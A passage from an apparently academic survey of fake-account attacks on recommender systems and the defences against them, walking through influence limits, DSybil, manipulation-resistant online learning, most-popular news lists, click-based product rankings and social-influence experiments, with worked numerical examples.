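With real held-out users, as in the Netflix experiment, the algorithm no longer generates the ratings. This solves only half of the problem, because the measure still treats the clean prediction as correct. A real person who dislikes nine products in ten would still produce a distortion of 0.69, even though the attacked system would predict that person's ratings better than the clean one.

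Held-out users have rated only the products they chose to try, and a test on them, unlike a theorem, doesn't cover every possible data set. Small groups also provide few observations. Under-18s are 3.7% of users in the MovieLens data that Ungruh and colleagues used, so a random test set of 1,000 people would contain about 37 of them. With one like-or-dislike prediction for each and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be almost seven percentage points, which could easily hide a serious effect.

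An operator, unlike an experimenter, can't be sure that the held-out accounts are genuine. Van Roy and Yan reproduced this difficulty when they tuned their algorithms for the attacked systems, choosing the settings that best predicted a random 20% of all accounts, including fakes. They then measured distortion on genuine users only, which an operator might not be able to do.

A separate reference model gives the researcher more control. The researcher fits a different model to the honest data, draws simulated users from it, and scores both the clean and attacked predictions against the simulated users' ratings. Because the clean system can now be wrong, the measured damage can be negative, which is the correct result when an attack accidentally improves the predictions. The researcher can also simulate as many people with rare tastes as the test requires, and have them rate products that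 few real users have tried.

A reference model adds a second set of assumptions. If it learns from the same ratings as the recommender, it may fail on the same people the recommender does, and it will be biased towards any algorithm that resembles it. Building a separate model for a minority does not reliably solve this. When Ungruh and colleagues trained the recommender on children's data alone, its accuracy for children fell in all three data sets, by about a third for films. Testing against several different reference models would at least reveal conclusions that depend on one of them, but it would take more work and might not give a single answer.

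The easiest fix is to report accuracy alongside distortion, for both the attacked and the clean system. The next table does this for three kinds of people in the 0.9 and 0.1 example, once their histories are very long. The honest data contains nobody similar to the last two kinds.

| Products the person likes | RMS distortion of the next prediction | Clean predictions correct | Attacked predictions correct |
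|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.57 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 10% | 90% |

None of these people loses accuracy, although the distortion ranges from zero to 0.80. In the middle row, the attacked system predicts about 0.9 for half of these people and about 0.1 for the rest, and the two predictions are equally good. Someone who looked only at distortion would conclude that the attack had badly damaged two of the three groups.

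Reporting accuracy requires actual ratings, so it has the same gaps in coverage as held-out users. It also gives the operator two numbers that may rank algorithms differently, and someone has to decide how much accuracy without an attack to give up for a smaller loss under attack. An average over the whole site can miss an effect as concentrated as the one on Steam, which is a reason to report both numbers by group. The researcher should choose the groups before looking at the results, since Liem and colleagues note that how users are divided can change the answer.

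## Judging ratings by what honest users later report

Measuring accuracy under attack requires people's actual ratings, which arrive only after the system has made its prediction. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, use these later ratings to defend against manipulation. They count another account's rating as helpful if it moved the prediction closer to what the recipient later reported, and as harmful if it moved the prediction further away. This doesn't require modelling the recipient's tastes or deciding which of the other accounts are fake.

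### Scoring each rating

The method, called the Influence Limiter, treats each recipient of recommendations separately. Suppose the recipient, or target, is Ana, and the system predicts the probability that she will find an item good. Other people's ratings of the item arrive one after another, and the system records how far each one moves the prediction. After Ana tries the item and reports whether it was good, the system credits or debits each rater for the change their rating made in the prediction's error.

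One way to measure the error is to score a good item as 1 and a bad one as 0, then square the difference between the score and the prediction. The table shows what happens to a rater who moved the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Ana's verdict | Squared error at 0.5 | Squared error at 0.9 | Change in the rater's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.25 | 0.01 | +0.24 |
| Bad | 0.25 | 0.81 | −0.56 |

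Because the penalty is larger than the reward, the move gains credit on average only if the item has more than a 70% chance of being good. A rater who knows that the chance is 90% expects to gain 0.16 in credit by moving the prediction to 0.9. Moving it to 1.0 would reduce the expected credit to 0.15. A rater who wants as much influence as possible therefore does best by rating honestly.

Resnick and Sami took this idea from prediction markets, where traders profit or lose according to how their trades change the market's forecast. A trader who repeats what the price already reflects earns nothing. Likewise, if a second rater agrees that Ana's prediction should be 0.9, the prediction doesn't move and the second rater gets no credit.

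### A limit on each account's damage

A manipulator could accept the debits and open another account. Resnick and Sami therefore give each account a small starting balance and limit how far each rating can move a prediction, so that a rating can never do more damage than the account's balance would cover.

For squared error, a simple rule keeps an account's balance from falling below zero. If the balance is at least 1, the account's ratings have full effect. If the balance is lower, say 0.2, a rating moves the prediction only 20% as far as it otherwise would. The full move can raise the error on one item by at most 1, and a fifth of the move raises it by at most a fifth of what the full move would, so the account can lose at most 0.2.

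In their 2008 summary of their work, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The Influence Limiter meets this definition by giving each account a starting balance of c/n. Helpful ratings add to the balance and let the account do more damage later, but its net damage never exceeds c/n. The net damage from n accounts is therefore at most n × c/n = c.

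Suppose the operator chooses n = 100 and c = 1, so each account starts with 0.01. A new fake account that tries to move Ana's prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 moves it only to 0.504. If she finds the item bad, the account loses about 0.004. Over time, all 100 accounts together can do less net damage than the 1.12 that two unrestricted moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on bad items would do.

Resnick and Sami's limit depends on the number of fake accounts, whereas Van Roy and Yan's depends on the fake share of all accounts. Resnick and Sami's holds even if there are no honest raters. It also covers real people's verdicts, while Van Roy and Yan average over simulated users. But it applies to one target at a time, so the same 100 accounts could do up to 1 unit of damage to every user on the site.

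### What honest raters lose

The system can't distinguish a new honest account from a new fake one, so it restricts both. The next table shows how long an honest rater would have to wait for full influence under the simple rule, with c = 1. Without the limit, each of this rater's ratings would move a prediction for Ana from 0.5 to 0.9, and Ana always finds the item good. The last column shows how much improvement in Ana's predictions the limit prevents during the wait.

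| Fake accounts allowed for | Starting balance | Ratings before full influence | Total error reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 43 | 9.1 |

Each hundredfold increase in the number of fakes adds 14 ratings to the wait, because each correct rating at first raises the balance by about 40%. Resnick and Sami proved more generally that the total information the limits discard from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c). This loss is one-off, and a rater who keeps giving useful ratings eventually has full influence.

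It is less clear whether most raters would get that far. A rater builds up a balance only on items that Ana also rates. In Van Roy and Yan's Netflix sample, two people who each picked 40 of the 500 films at random would have about three in common. Real overlaps are larger because many people watch the same popular films, but 15 useful ratings for the same target is still a lot to require. Resnick and Sami suggest that future research look for a safe way to combine evidence from several targets.

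### Why unlimited fake accounts defeat the system

In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, also from 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that any (n, c)-robust algorithm must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a constant factor, so a better algorithm might shorten the wait, but it would grow with n at the same rate.

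Their proof uses fake accounts that rate each item good or bad by tossing a coin. Each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about ten items in a row. If a manipulator has a thousand accounts, about one will have a perfect record after ten items. With a million accounts, almost a thousand will, and it takes 20 items to get the number down to about one. Until then, the lucky guessers look exactly like honest people who share Ana's taste. A system that trusts those people early must also trust the guessers, whose later ratings are still random.

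If the number of fake accounts, n, can grow without limit, the evidence a robust system needs before it can use anyone's ratings also grows without limit. An honest person rates only a finite number of items, so the system would have to discard all of that person's information. In the Influence Limiter, the starting balance c/n would shrink to zero, and an account with no balance can't change a prediction or earn credit. Any positive starting balance would let a manipulator with enough accounts do unlimited damage. A robust recommender can therefore be useful only if something, such as the cost of opening an account, limits the number of fake accounts.

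Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, a 2009 paper, say that their system can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities over time. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their guarantee depends on the number that vote on any one object. They designed DSybil for sites like the news-sharing site Digg, where a user, whom they call Alice, picks a story, reads it and reports whether it was good. The system uses her reports to decide which voters to trust. Their measure of damage is the number of bad objects she consumes, which is at most of order

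D × log M

where M is the largest number of fake identities voting on any one object. D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes together cover a large share of the good objects, such as 60%.

DSybil can tolerate very large attacks because its bound grows with the logarithm of M. Raising M from a million to ten billion increases the bound by only two-thirds. To keep M from growing further, DSybil makes voters solve computational puzzles once an object has received a very large number of votes, such as a billion. If each identity must spend one minute a week on a puzzle, one computer can maintain 10,080 identities, so casting ten billion votes would take about a million computers.

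Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg. When objects had up to ten billion fake votes each and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of its recommendations were bad. This fell to about 6% for users who had used the system for a day before the attack, and to 4% for those who had used it for a month. These results depend on D being small, so DSybil does need some assumptions about honest users. Yu and colleagues found that D is typically small because a few honest users cast a very large number of votes.

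Truong, Kiyavash and Borkar later criticised recommendation algorithms that need voters with exactly the user's taste, or voters who rate most of the objects. They proposed an algorithm without either requirement, proved an upper bound on its loss and reported that it outperformed DSybil in simulations.

### When the later verdict misleads

All of these methods assume that the recipient reports honestly. For a single target, this is fairly safe, because a fake account that files false verdicts spoils only its own recommendations. But Resnick and Sami also allow the target to be a group of people who all receive the same recommendations. A fake account in that group could praise a bad item to give credit to its accomplices, who could then mislead everyone else in the group.

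An account also loses only if an honest user later reports on the item. Suppose a manipulator lowers the prediction for a rival's film from 0.5 to 0.1. If Ana watched the film and reported that she enjoyed it, the manipulator's account would lose 0.56. But she is unlikely to watch a film with a prediction of 0.1, and if she doesn't, the account loses nothing. Promoting an item is riskier for the manipulator, because a successful promotion leads Ana to try the item and report on it.

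DSybil accepts only positive votes, which rules out this way of demoting an item, and Yu and colleagues prove that negative votes cannot reduce the loss in their setting. But their measure of loss counts only the bad objects that Alice consumes, not the good ones she misses. A voter who pushes a good story off her screen by promoting another good story does no damage by this measure.

Missing verdicts can also make an uninformed account look well informed. Suppose Ana would like half of all films, but she chooses carefully and likes 80% of those she watches. A fake account with full influence rates every film highly, which moves each prediction from 0.5 to 0.8. The account gains 0.21 when she likes the film and loses 0.39 when she doesn't.

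| Films that Ana reports on | Share she likes | Account's average credit per film |
|---|---|---|
| All films | 50% | −0.09 |
| Only those she chose | 80% | +0.09 |

The account's ratings aren't based on any knowledge of the films, yet it earns credit because Ana has already filtered out most films she would dislike. It can later use this credit to promote a bad film. Resnick and Sami list adjusting for this selection bias as an open problem.

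Ana's verdict may also depend on the prediction she saw. Suppose she has a 50% chance of reporting that a mediocre film was good, but a prediction of 0.9 raises that chance to 75%. An account that moved the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 would have lost 0.16 on average if the prediction hadn't influenced her verdict, but instead it gains 0.04 on average. The manipulation removes the evidence against it, so the account ends up with more influence than before.

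The damage an account can do also depends on when verdicts arrive. A new account with a balance of 0.01 might rate 200 films before Ana reports on any of them. If each rating does 0.004 of damage, the total is 0.8, or 80 times the account's balance. The cap of c/n holds only if the system sets aside part of the balance for each pending verdict, which would restrict honest newcomers even more.

### Damage that the scoring misses

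Resnick and Sami call their measure of damage myopic. It counts the immediate change that a rating makes to a prediction, but not the rating's effect on later predictions after more ratings arrive. They warn that this weakness is more serious in a recommender than in a prediction market. A trader who wants to mislead other traders has to guess how they will react, but a manipulator can often work out in advance how a well-known algorithm will respond.

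Suppose a fake rating leaves Ana's prediction for a film at 0.5 but makes the algorithm treat Eva as more similar to Ana than she is. Eva then honestly rates the film highly, and Ana's prediction rises to 0.9 instead of 0.6. Ana dislikes the film. The system debits Eva 0.56 instead of 0.11, although the fake account caused the extra 0.45 of damage. Eva therefore loses influence over Ana's later predictions, and the fake account, which loses nothing, can repeat the manipulation.

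An account can also earn credit for information that Ana would have received anyway. Suppose a fake account has built up full influence, and a film that almost everybody enjoys comes out. The account rates it first and raises Ana's prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, which earns 0.24. Dan's rating would have raised it by the same amount an hour later, but now he earns nothing. The account then uses up that 0.24 by raising the prediction for a bad film from 0.5 to 0.7.

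| | Film everyone enjoys | Bad film | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final prediction without the fake account | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Final prediction with the fake account | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

By the Influence Limiter's accounting, the net damage is zero, but Ana's total error is 0.24 higher than it would have been without the fake account. The manipulator can repeat this whenever an obvious success comes out, so the limit of c doesn't apply to damage measured against what would have happened without the fake account. The Influence Limiter compares each prediction with the one just before it, and the fake account may already have affected both.

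DSybil partly addresses the problem of redundant help. If the voters Alice already trusts are giving her enough help, the system doesn't increase its trust in anyone. This prevents fake accounts from gaining trust by endorsing things that trusted voters have already identified, but it also slows down honest newcomers.

### Comparing honest users with a group that pools its data

An operator could measure how well honest users do overall instead of scoring individual ratings. Christiano's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), compares their results with those of an idealised group whose members know from the start who is honest, pool all their data and learn from nobody else. He circulated part of this work in 2014 as *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* and published it at a conference in 2016.

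In the simplest version, the system has a fixed set of strategies, such as rules for choosing a hotel. Each time a user needs a recommendation, the system picks a strategy, and the user then reports how badly every strategy would have done. This report is a loss between −1 and 1. For any group of users H, Christiano defines

regret of H = (total loss of users in H) − (total loss of the best single strategy on the same decisions)

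The system never learns which users belong to H. Christiano proves a limit on the regret that holds for every possible H at once:

regret of H ≤ a constant × [ηT + (m + ln S)/η]

Here T is the number of decisions by all users, m is the number of users outside H, S is the number of strategies, and η is a learning rate that the operator sets in advance. Suppose each user makes k decisions and a fraction α of users is outside H. If the operator chooses η well and S isn't enormous, the average regret per user is roughly √(kα).

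If 10% of users are outside H, √(kα) is 1 after ten decisions and 10 after a thousand, ignoring the constant, so the regret per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Christiano acknowledges that the guarantee offers little protection until each user has made at least a handful of decisions.

The algorithm does this by keeping a separate record for each strategy and learning whose reports should count towards it. If manipulators report terrible results for a good strategy for choosing hotels, the algorithm gradually stops counting their reports towards that strategy's record, so the strategy can still gain weight from honest reports. If manipulators praise a bad strategy, the algorithm learns to count their reports towards its record and ignore those of honest users, but the strategy then has little influence on what honest users see. If some strategy would have served H consistently better than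 the system did, its record over H's decisions would keep improving until the system followed it.

H can be any set of users with similar tastes, honest or not, and several groups with incompatible tastes can each have a guarantee. But the bound above is weak for small groups, because it assumes that anyone outside the group could be a manipulator. For a group that makes up 1% of users, it allows a regret of roughly 100 × √k per member, which is more than one unit per decision until each member has made 10,000 decisions.

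Another version in Christiano's thesis suits minorities better. It assigns each user a prior probability of belonging to H, and its bound depends on the number of decisions made by H instead of by everyone. With that probability set to 1%, the regret for the same small group is roughly 2.4 × √k per member, again ignoring constants, and falls below one unit per decision after about six decisions. This version also prevents manipulators from weakening the guarantee by submitting huge numbers of reports from each account.

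Friendships between users can improve the guarantee further, because honest people may have few manipulators among their friends even on a site with many fake accounts. Christiano's bound can then use the share of links that connect H to outsiders in place of α, and he says this can be useful even after one decision per user. The full theorem adds a term of about (ln d)/d, where d is each user's number of friends. With 100 friends each, this term is 0.046, so even if no honest user had a manipulator as a friend, the bound would be roughly what it would be with 5% of users outside H.

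Unlimited accounts remain a problem for all of these versions, because each additional manipulator can add to the regret. Christiano suggests that charging every account an entry fee and redistributing the money among users might compensate honest users for the damage, but leaves this as an open problem.

### The cost of assuming nothing about tastes

Recommending films or shops is harder than choosing one strategy, because the system has to judge many items separately. In Christiano's version of collaborative filtering, users encounter items one at a time, and the system decides whether they should try each one. The benchmark is the loss H would have had by choosing the best possible set of items in advance and trying only those.

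With a well-chosen learning rate, his bound on the total regret is of order N^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where N is the number of users and items combined. If k is the number of decisions per user or item, the bound is of order k^(2/3) for each. He also proves that no algorithm can guarantee less than order √k. For k = 1,000, the two values are 100 and about 32, ignoring constants, so a better algorithm may exist. His algorithm would also be slow on a large site, because the computation at each step grows faster than the square of the number of users.

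In this version, users report only on items they have tried. That is manageable when the choice is whether to try one item, but Christiano shows that it becomes a serious obstacle when the system has to choose among many. If there are 1,000 hotels and users learn only about the hotels they stay in, no algorithm can guarantee a result close to the pooled benchmark before each user has made about 500 bookings.

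In his proof, an independent coin toss for each user and hotel decides whether that user's first stay there will be good or bad. Afterwards, he picks a hotel that at most half of the users tried and defines H as those who never stayed there but would have liked it. In hindsight, H could have done perfectly by always choosing that hotel. But because the tosses were independent, the system could not have learned from anyone's experience who would like it.

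Awerbuch and Kleinberg had proved a stronger guarantee for this kind of problem by assuming that all honest users get the same average result from a given option at a given time. That assumption rules out Christiano's example, because the system can then use one honest guest's stay to help predict everyone else's. Without any assumption about how honest users' tastes are related, the system can't learn much from Ben's stay at a hotel about whether it would suit Ana.

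The pooled benchmark also takes the decisions that honest users faced as given. Suppose fake reviews drive the good hotels out of business, so honest users see only bad ones. The best set of hotels for H is then empty. If the system recommends none of the bad hotels, H's regret on those decisions is zero, even though its members would have had good places to stay without the attack.

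## When honest users respond to what the system shows them

Christiano's benchmark takes the options that honest users faced as given, even if an attack changed them. Attacks often do change them, because the system learns from what people choose, and people mostly choose from what it shows them. A few fake clicks can therefore lead to many honest clicks that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and these honest clicks remain in the data after the operator deletes the fake ones.

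### Direct and total effects

Suppose a news site has two articles and puts the one with more clicks on top. Article A has 50 clicks and Article B has 48. In each round, ten honest readers arrive, and seven click the top article, whichever it is, while three click the other. Before the first round, a manipulator adds five fake clicks to B.

The direct effect of the attack is the change it would cause if honest users clicked exactly as they would have without it. The total effect also includes the changes in honest clicks. The table shows B's lead over A.

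| Rounds completed | No attack | Fakes added, honest clicks unchanged | Fakes added, honest readers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +3 | +3 |
| 1 | −6 | −1 | +7 |
| 2 | −10 | −5 | +11 |
| 3 | −14 | −9 | +15 |
| 5 | −22 | −17 | +23 |

After five rounds, the direct effect on B's lead is 5 clicks and the total effect is 45. B would lose the top place after one round if honest clicks were unchanged, but because readers respond to what the system shows them, B never loses it.

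Comparisons on a fixed log miss this. An investigator who deletes the five fakes from the attacked log after round five finds B still ahead by 18. An experimenter who adds five fakes to the finished clean log finds A still ahead by 17. Both would conclude that the fakes didn't affect the ranking, although B has held the top place for five rounds in which A would have held it without the fakes.

The total effect is also not proportional to the number of fake clicks. One fake click would leave B behind by 50 to 49 and would not change any honest reader's behavior. Three would put B ahead by one click and have a total effect of 43.

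Holding honest behaviour fixed can also overstate an attack's effect. Suppose a site ranks films by average rating, and an obscure film has two honest ratings of 3. Four fake ratings of 5 raise its average from 3.00 to 4.33. The average would stay there if nobody responded, but the film's high position attracts 20 viewers who each give it a 2, and its average falls to 2.54. The attack lowers the film's score, although it also leads 20 people to watch a film they dislike.

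*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how a similar correction could spread through a crowd. Many people choose the most popular option, but a substantial number choose the better one instead. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option may eventually become the most popular.

### Most-popular lists

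Many news sites display a list of their most-read articles. Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2014), in *The “Most Popular News” Recommender*, showed that such a list is easy to manipulate if it has a fixed cut-off, because an article that misses the list by a few clicks goes on to lose far more readers than that. They found that a list drawn at random, with better chances for popular articles, was harder to manipulate.

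Their earlier conference paper, *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems* (2012), describes a simulation with 200 articles, a list of ten and 1,500 readers. The articles start with random click counts between 0 and 1,000, except that the 11th has exactly one click fewer than the 10th. Each reader chooses from the list with a set probability and otherwise picks one of the other 190 articles at random. In one version, readers who choose from the list are equally likely to click any of the ten articles. In the other, the chance falls steadily from 18% for first place to 2% for tenth.

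The table shows how many honest clicks an article could expect from all 1,500 readers under the first version.

| Chance that a reader uses the list | Article on the list | Article off the list | Gain from being listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 135 | 1 | 134 |
| 50% | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 25% | 38 | 6 | 32 |
| 10% | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Two fake clicks at the start are enough to move the 11th article into tenth place. If readers use the list 90% of the time, those two clicks bring the article about 134 honest ones. The attack is much less effective if readers favour the top of the list, since tenth place then attracts only about 25 clicks.

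Under random selection, the system draws ten articles for each reader, and an article's chance of being drawn is proportional to its clicks. The 11th article would have about 945 clicks, so ten fakes raise its chance by about 1%. Over the whole simulation, the fakes would bring it roughly 0.1 extra honest clicks. In the two-article example, if the site draws the top article for each reader in proportion to clicks, the expected total effect of the five fakes after 50 readers is 5.9 clicks instead of 45.

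A drawback of random selection is that it often lists less popular articles. Prawesh and Padmanabhan found that the listed articles had roughly a third fewer clicks than the ten most popular, a shortfall they describe as small. Their measure treats clicks as a sign of quality, so a list that exactly reproduces manipulated counts would score as perfectly accurate.

Prawesh and Padmanabhan also measured how far the articles' shares of clicks moved from their initial shares, using the same KL divergence as Van Roy and Yan. The fixed list caused more distortion than the random one. They assume the initial shares reflect readers' true preferences and use them as the baseline, so the distortion can be large even without manipulators.

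As an alternative, they adapted Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter to give less weight to clicks on articles that receive them unusually fast. This worked about as well as random selection against 50 fake clicks, but it could miss an attack with ten. If readers use the list 90% of the time, a listed article normally receives nine clicks from the first hundred readers. An article that receives ten fake clicks in that period therefore looks normal, and the formula gives its later clicks full weight. If it receives 50, the formula reduces that weight to 18%.

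*A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems* (Prawesh and Padmanabhan, 2021) later combined the two methods in one formula. An article's chance of selection is proportional to its clicks raised to a power. With a power of 1, an article with 110 clicks is 1.1 times as likely to be selected as one with 100. With a power of 10 it is 2.6 times as likely, and with a power of 50 it is 117 times as likely. As the power grows, the method approaches a fixed cut-off, and small early advantages matter more.

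### Customers who stop looking

Online shops face a similar problem when they use customers' clicks to learn which products to rank highest. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) models a customer who looks at products one at a time from the top. Each product has a fixed probability of being acceptable to her. If a product is acceptable, she clicks on it and stops. Otherwise she either leaves, with a probability that depends on the product's position, or looks at the next product.

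Suppose customers accept one product 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. The harm from putting the worse product first depends on how many customers leave after rejecting it.

| Share who leave after rejecting the first product | Clicks per 100 customers, better product first | Clicks per 100 customers, worse product first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 72 |
| 50% | 66 | 51 |
| 100% | 60 | 30 |

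Up to F of the T visitors are fake. A fake user can click on any product or leave without clicking, and can base that choice on everything that has happened so far. The shop sees each visitor's click and the position where the visitor stopped, but it can't tell which visitors are honest.

The best ranking puts products in order of their click probabilities. The shop's regret is the expected number of honest clicks under this ranking minus the expected number under the shop's own ranking, when F fake users follow the most damaging strategy available to them. Fake clicks don't count as a gain or a loss, but they do damage later, when the shop relies on false estimates to rank products for honest customers.

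Regret is measured against the best possible ranking, not the ranking the shop would have shown without fakes. The shop incurs some regret while it is still learning, even when every user is honest, so the damage from the attack is only the regret added beyond that amount.

Golrezaei and colleagues first examine upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard learning method. UCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each product's observed click rate, with a larger allowance for products that fewer people have seen, and ranks the product with the highest total first. In their example, honest customers look only at the top position, where they always click on Product 1 and click on Product 2 half of the time. The attack has two phases.

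1. The first fake users don't click on anything, so both products look bad.
2. The next ones click on Product 2 whenever it is on top and never click on Product 1.

UCB then keeps Product 2 on top for the honest customers. The attack needs about 4 × (log T)² fake users. With a million visitors and natural logarithms, that is about 760, or 0.08% of the total, and the shop loses almost 500,000 honest clicks. If the shop already had data from a million honest customers, with half shown each product, adding the same fakes would change each product's click rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

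Clicks on Product 2 alone would not cause lasting damage. Honest customers would see it, click on it only half the time and bring its estimate back down. Refusing to click on Product 1 does more harm because it takes the product out of view, so honest customers can't correct its estimate.

When the shop knows F, Golrezaei and colleagues' Fake-Aware Ranking algorithm avoids this problem. It places one product permanently above another only if the evidence would support that order whatever the F fake users had done. To check this, it widens the uncertainty around each product's click rate by F divided by the number of visitors who have looked at the product. With 760 fake users and 10,000 visitors, the extra margin is 7.6 percentage points in each direction.

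The algorithm's regret is of order log T + F if the number of products and the gaps between their click rates stay fixed. In the two-product example, the explicit limit in the proof is about 6,900 lost clicks, compared with almost 500,000 under UCB. The limit grows quickly with the number of products. With 100 products, it is about 40,000 lost clicks per fake user, so for a million visitors it guarantees nothing once there are more than 25 fake users. The algorithm may do much better in practice.

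A second algorithm doesn't need F as an input. It runs several learners at once and assigns each visitor to one of them at random. The first learner gets about half of the visitors, the second a quarter, and so on. The tenth gets about one in a thousand, so if there are 1,000 fakes, it gets only about one of them. Its conclusions are reliable but slow to arrive, so the algorithm passes them to the busier learners and speeds up the slower learners with some of the feedback from the busier ones. The algorithm's regret is of order F × log T, a weaker guarantee than the first algorithm's, but it performed better in simulations.

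### Experiments with real people

The customers in Golrezaei and colleagues' model react only to a product's position in the ranking. Their opinion of the product doesn't depend on that position or on how many others have clicked on it. Real people may also change their minds when they see what others think.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote, or neither. An artificial up-vote made positive votes 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. At that average, one false up-vote would add 3 points to a comment that would otherwise have finished with 12.

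Down-votes had no such lasting effect. They prompted more down-votes but also more up-votes from other users. The down-voted comments ended with slightly higher scores than untreated comments, though the difference was not statistically significant. A fixed-behaviour estimate would therefore understate the effect of a false up-vote here and overstate that of a false down-vote. Users could correct a down-vote because they still saw the comment, whereas the customers in Golrezaei and colleagues' study never see the product that fake users have pushed out of view.

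The artificial votes could have changed who voted or how people judged the comments. In his website post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports little evidence that these votes attracted a different kind of voter. More people voted, but the balance of up-votes also shifted within groups of users. He concludes that changes of opinion explain at least part of the result.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the whole popularity chart of an online music market, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. The market's 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false chart also led participants to download fewer songs overall, which would not show up in a comparison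 of the songs' shares of downloads.

In such a market, other people's choices may mainly influence what people try. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) analysed data from an earlier version with about 14,000 users and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected only the decision to listen. This supports a model like Golrezaei and colleagues' for music, where people can judge a song by listening to it. Such a model fits less well where people see a score while giving their own.

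*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) describes the MovieLens experiment that Lam and Riedl reported, in which users shifted their ratings towards the displayed prediction even when it was false.

Suppose ten people have rated a film 3, ten fake accounts have rated it 5, and the site displays the average of 4. Eighty more honest people would each give it a 3 on their own, but they move a fifth of the way towards the average displayed when they rate. After 100 ratings, the average is 3.28, compared with 3.20 if the display had no influence. Deleting the fake ratings then leaves an average of 3.09 rather than 3, because the displayed average raised the later honest ratings.

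Users could also tell that something was wrong with the predictions. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, they lost trust over time in systems that gave false predictions. Distrust could reduce the influence of a false prediction, but it could also drive users away, which would not appear as damage in a log of ratings.

### When clean worlds end differently

If people respond to each other, there may be no single outcome that would have occurred without the attack. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) described an earlier music market with 14,341 participants. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts.

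The worlds had the same songs and no manipulators, but different songs became popular in different worlds. Success was less predictable when social influence was stronger. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A researcher who compared one clean world with one attacked world could easily mistake this ordinary variation for the effect of an attack.

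Pólya's urn, one of the models behind Prawesh and Padmanabhan's theoretical results, shows the problem in its simplest form. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The urn is equivalent to a site with two articles that start with one click each. The site shows each reader one article, chosen with probability proportional to its clicks, and the reader clicks on it.

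The share of clicks eventually settles in every run, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0% and 100%. A manipulator now adds one fake click to Article B at the start.

| Article B's final share | No fake click | One fake click |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 67% |
| Chance of less than 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of more than 90% | 10% | 19% |

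After a million clicks, the fake click is a negligible part of B's count, but it has raised B's expected share by 17 percentage points. If a researcher runs each version once, B still has a one-in-three chance of doing worse in the attacked run than in the clean one.

Here the baseline is the whole range of clean outcomes, so the average shift describes only part of the damage. An operator may care more about the chance that a harmful article takes over the site. If taking over means a share above 90%, the fake click has nearly doubled that chance.

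### Comparing two sets of runs

A researcher can estimate both ranges by repeating the simulation with and without the attack. With ten independent runs of each urn, the difference in averages would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The true difference is 17 points, so ten runs would often fail to detect it. With a hundred runs of each, the standard error falls below 4 points.

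Pairing each clean run with one attacked run that has the same users, items and random seed can reduce the noise. The researcher then analyses the differences within pairs. Pairing helps less as the runs diverge, because the same random numbers then determine responses to different recommendations.

Li, Shao and Lyu (2026), in *CoSimRec*, used ten such pairs to measure attacks in a feedback loop. Their main experiments had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, 40 of which the fake accounts promoted. Over 30 steps, the system showed each honest user ten items, recorded the user's responses and updated its rankings. They measured damage as the promoted items' share of places on honest users' lists, minus their share in the matching clean run.

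The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, for the larger of two attacks. The mixed method combined popularity with other signals, such as how well an item matched the user's interests.

| Ranking method | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Popularity | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
| Mixed | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

The random rankings, which ignored clicks, are a useful check. The promoted items were available in both the clean and the attacked runs, and their share didn't rise under these rankings.

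Li and colleagues used a sign-flip test to check whether the increases could be due to chance. If an attack has no effect, each of the ten differences is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 1,024 possible patterns of signs are equally likely. The test compares the observed average difference with the average under each pattern. All ten differences would have the same sign in only 2 of the patterns, or about 0.2% of the time. The six increases under popularity and mixed ranking remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Li and colleagues also resampled the ten pairs many times to estimate the likely size of each increase. For music under popularity ranking, the 95% interval was 45.6 to 48.6 points.

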